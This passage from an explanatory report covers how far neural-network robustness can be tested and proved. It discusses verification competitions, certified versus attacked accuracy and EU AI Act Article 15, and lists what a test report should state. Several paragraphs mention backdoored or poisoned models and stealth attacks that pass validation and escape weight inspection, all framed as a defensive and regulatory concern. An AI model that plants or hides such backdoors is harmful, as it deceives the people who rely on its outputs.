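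In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that exact methods could handle networks of up to about 100,000 units, and only if the developers had trained them in a way that restricted what they could learn. The tools now attempt much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose problems include VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million parameters, and a vision transformer. But network size is a poor measure of what a tool can prove, because a tool may easily verify a large network if only a few pixels can change, yet be unable in practice to verify a small one if every pixel can. The contest allows up to six hours for each set of problems, or an average of 3.6 minutes per picture for a set of 100, and a tool scores nothing for a picture it can't decide in time.

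A robustness proof holds for one picture and one perturbation limit. If a tool verifies 100 test pictures, it has proved nothing about the 101st, so the owner still has to estimate from the sample how often other pictures would pass.

The proof may also not match the program the owner runs, because many verification tools treat the network as exact arithmetic, whereas computers round every result. Ladner and colleagues tightened the contest's rules in 2026 because of this difference. An adversarial example now has to meet the limit on the input exactly, and if it changes the answer only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it can't be used to refute another tool's proof. The tools themselves may also contain errors. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a working adversarial example as proof that the other tool was wrong, so a false proof may go unnoticed if no other tool finds such an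 example.

Developers can also build a network so that its scores can't change quickly. Evans and Tanner's formula for the smallest harmful change to the weights, g/(√2·L), then works for changes to the input too. Here g is again the lead of the correct class, and L limits how fast the scores can change as the input moves. The simplest way to calculate L is to multiply together the most that each layer can stretch distances, but for an ordinary network the result is usually far too cautious. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, L is about a million, and even with a lead of 10 the certified radius is only 0.000007. Networks designed to keep L small avoid this problem, and *LipNeXt* extends the approach to models with a billion parameters. These certificates involve no sampling, but an owner can't obtain useful ones for an ordinary network that someone else has already trained.

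Certificates and attacks work best together, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for an unusual type of network, uses both. The bounds can be far apart. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of classifiers for network traffic, the share of inputs that withstood attack was up to 30 points higher than the certified share. Part of the gap arises because the share that withstood attack leaves out inputs the classifier got wrong before the attack, while the certified share counts them as failures.

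### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. These systems include medical devices and systems that judge people's creditworthiness, such as the bank's loan classifier in Goldwasser and colleagues' example. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use.

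The Act uses "robustness" differently from most machine-learning research. In Article 15, the word means resilience to unintended errors and faults. The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, along with data poisoning and model poisoning, and requires providers to take measures against them "where appropriate".

Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to unintended faults but only "resilient" to attacks. They read this as a slightly lower standard for attacks, which a provider can't control as well as its own mistakes. They also conclude that the Act doesn't expect complex models to resist every attack, because it accepts some remaining risk and takes the state of the art into account.

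The paragraph on attacks concerns "unauthorised third parties". If the bank buys a finished system with a backdoor hidden by the company that made it, the attacker is the provider, so the paragraph doesn't clearly apply. It fits better if the company supplied only a pre-trained component for a system that the bank built, since that would be a form of model poisoning.

Article 15 doesn't specify how large a perturbation a system must withstand, or on what share of inputs. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage, and the choice of method can change which system counts as more robust. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure robustness by how far accuracy falls under perturbation. On that measure, the older CIFAR-10 network with a proven bound beats the top entry on RobustBench, because its accuracy falls by 12 points under attack instead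 of 20. But it labels only 33% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 74% for the RobustBench entry.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the Commission has accepted and published, is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard under the Act appeared in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that it is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management in companies that provide AI systems. The others were still in development, so no harmonised standard covered testing a classifier against attacks.

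In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because of the delay. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide to compliance, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

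Some doubt that the extra time will solve the problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. How the standards are made is also in dispute. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

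### Regulation and the inevitability theorems

Bastounis and colleagues argue that rules written in general terms, without numbers, must take account of the inevitability theorems. If a small perturbation can always change a classifier's answer, no provider can build a fully resilient system or comply with a law that requires one.

The argument is weaker against Article 15 than against an absolute ban on vulnerability. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as requiring an appropriate level of protection, which allows for some successful attacks. The theorems also don't prove that classifiers for photographs must be fragile, because the best measurements suggest that photographs don't meet the theorems' assumptions. A provider can't cite the theorems to excuse a classifier with no robust accuracy when others reach 74% robust accuracy on the same pictures.

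The complaint about missing numbers is stronger, and it doesn't depend on any of the theorems. Every classifier that uses more than one label fails under a large enough perturbation, so a claim that a classifier is "resilient" can't be tested until someone chooses a perturbation size and a way to measure it. No single choice suits every system. A limit of 8/255 per pixel value is reasonable for an attacker who wants to hide the change from a person looking at the picture, but irrelevant to one who sticks a printed patch on a road sign. Bastounis and colleagues mention such patches, and spectacles that fool face recognition, as attacks that don't need to be invisible.

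A numerical threshold on test results would not be enough to rule out tampering. A model altered by a stealth attack can pass any realistic validation set, and some backdoors would escape an efficient inspection of the weights. A regulator would have to ask who trained the model, on what data, and who could have changed it since. Article 15 leaves room for these questions because it calls for measures to prevent and respond to attacks as well as to detect them.

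### What a test report should state

A reader can judge a test result only if the report gives the conditions under which it holds. For a classifier that might face an attacker, these are:

- **The system tested.** The report should give a cryptographic hash of the weights and describe everything else that affects the answer, including any processing of the input, added noise and compression. If the certificate is for an averaged classifier, the report should confirm that this is the version in use.
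- **The test data.** It should say how many inputs there were, where they came from and how often developers had used them before, and give a margin of error for each result.
- **The attacker.** It should state the largest permitted change, the norm that measures it, and whether the attacker can see the weights or only submit inputs.
- **The attacks.** It should name them, say whether anyone adapted them to this classifier, and show that they succeed when the limit is raised far enough.
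- **The proofs.** It should give the share of inputs with a certificate, the certified size and the chance that a certificate is false, and say how many cases the verifier left undecided.
- **The model's history.** It should say who trained the model and who has been able to edit it, since the other results can't rule out a hidden trigger.

Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy should all be measured as shares of the same complete set of test inputs, so that readers can compare them directly. For the older CIFAR-10 network with a proven bound, accuracy under attack is 0.4 percentage points above certified accuracy, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.9 points from testing 10,000 pictures.
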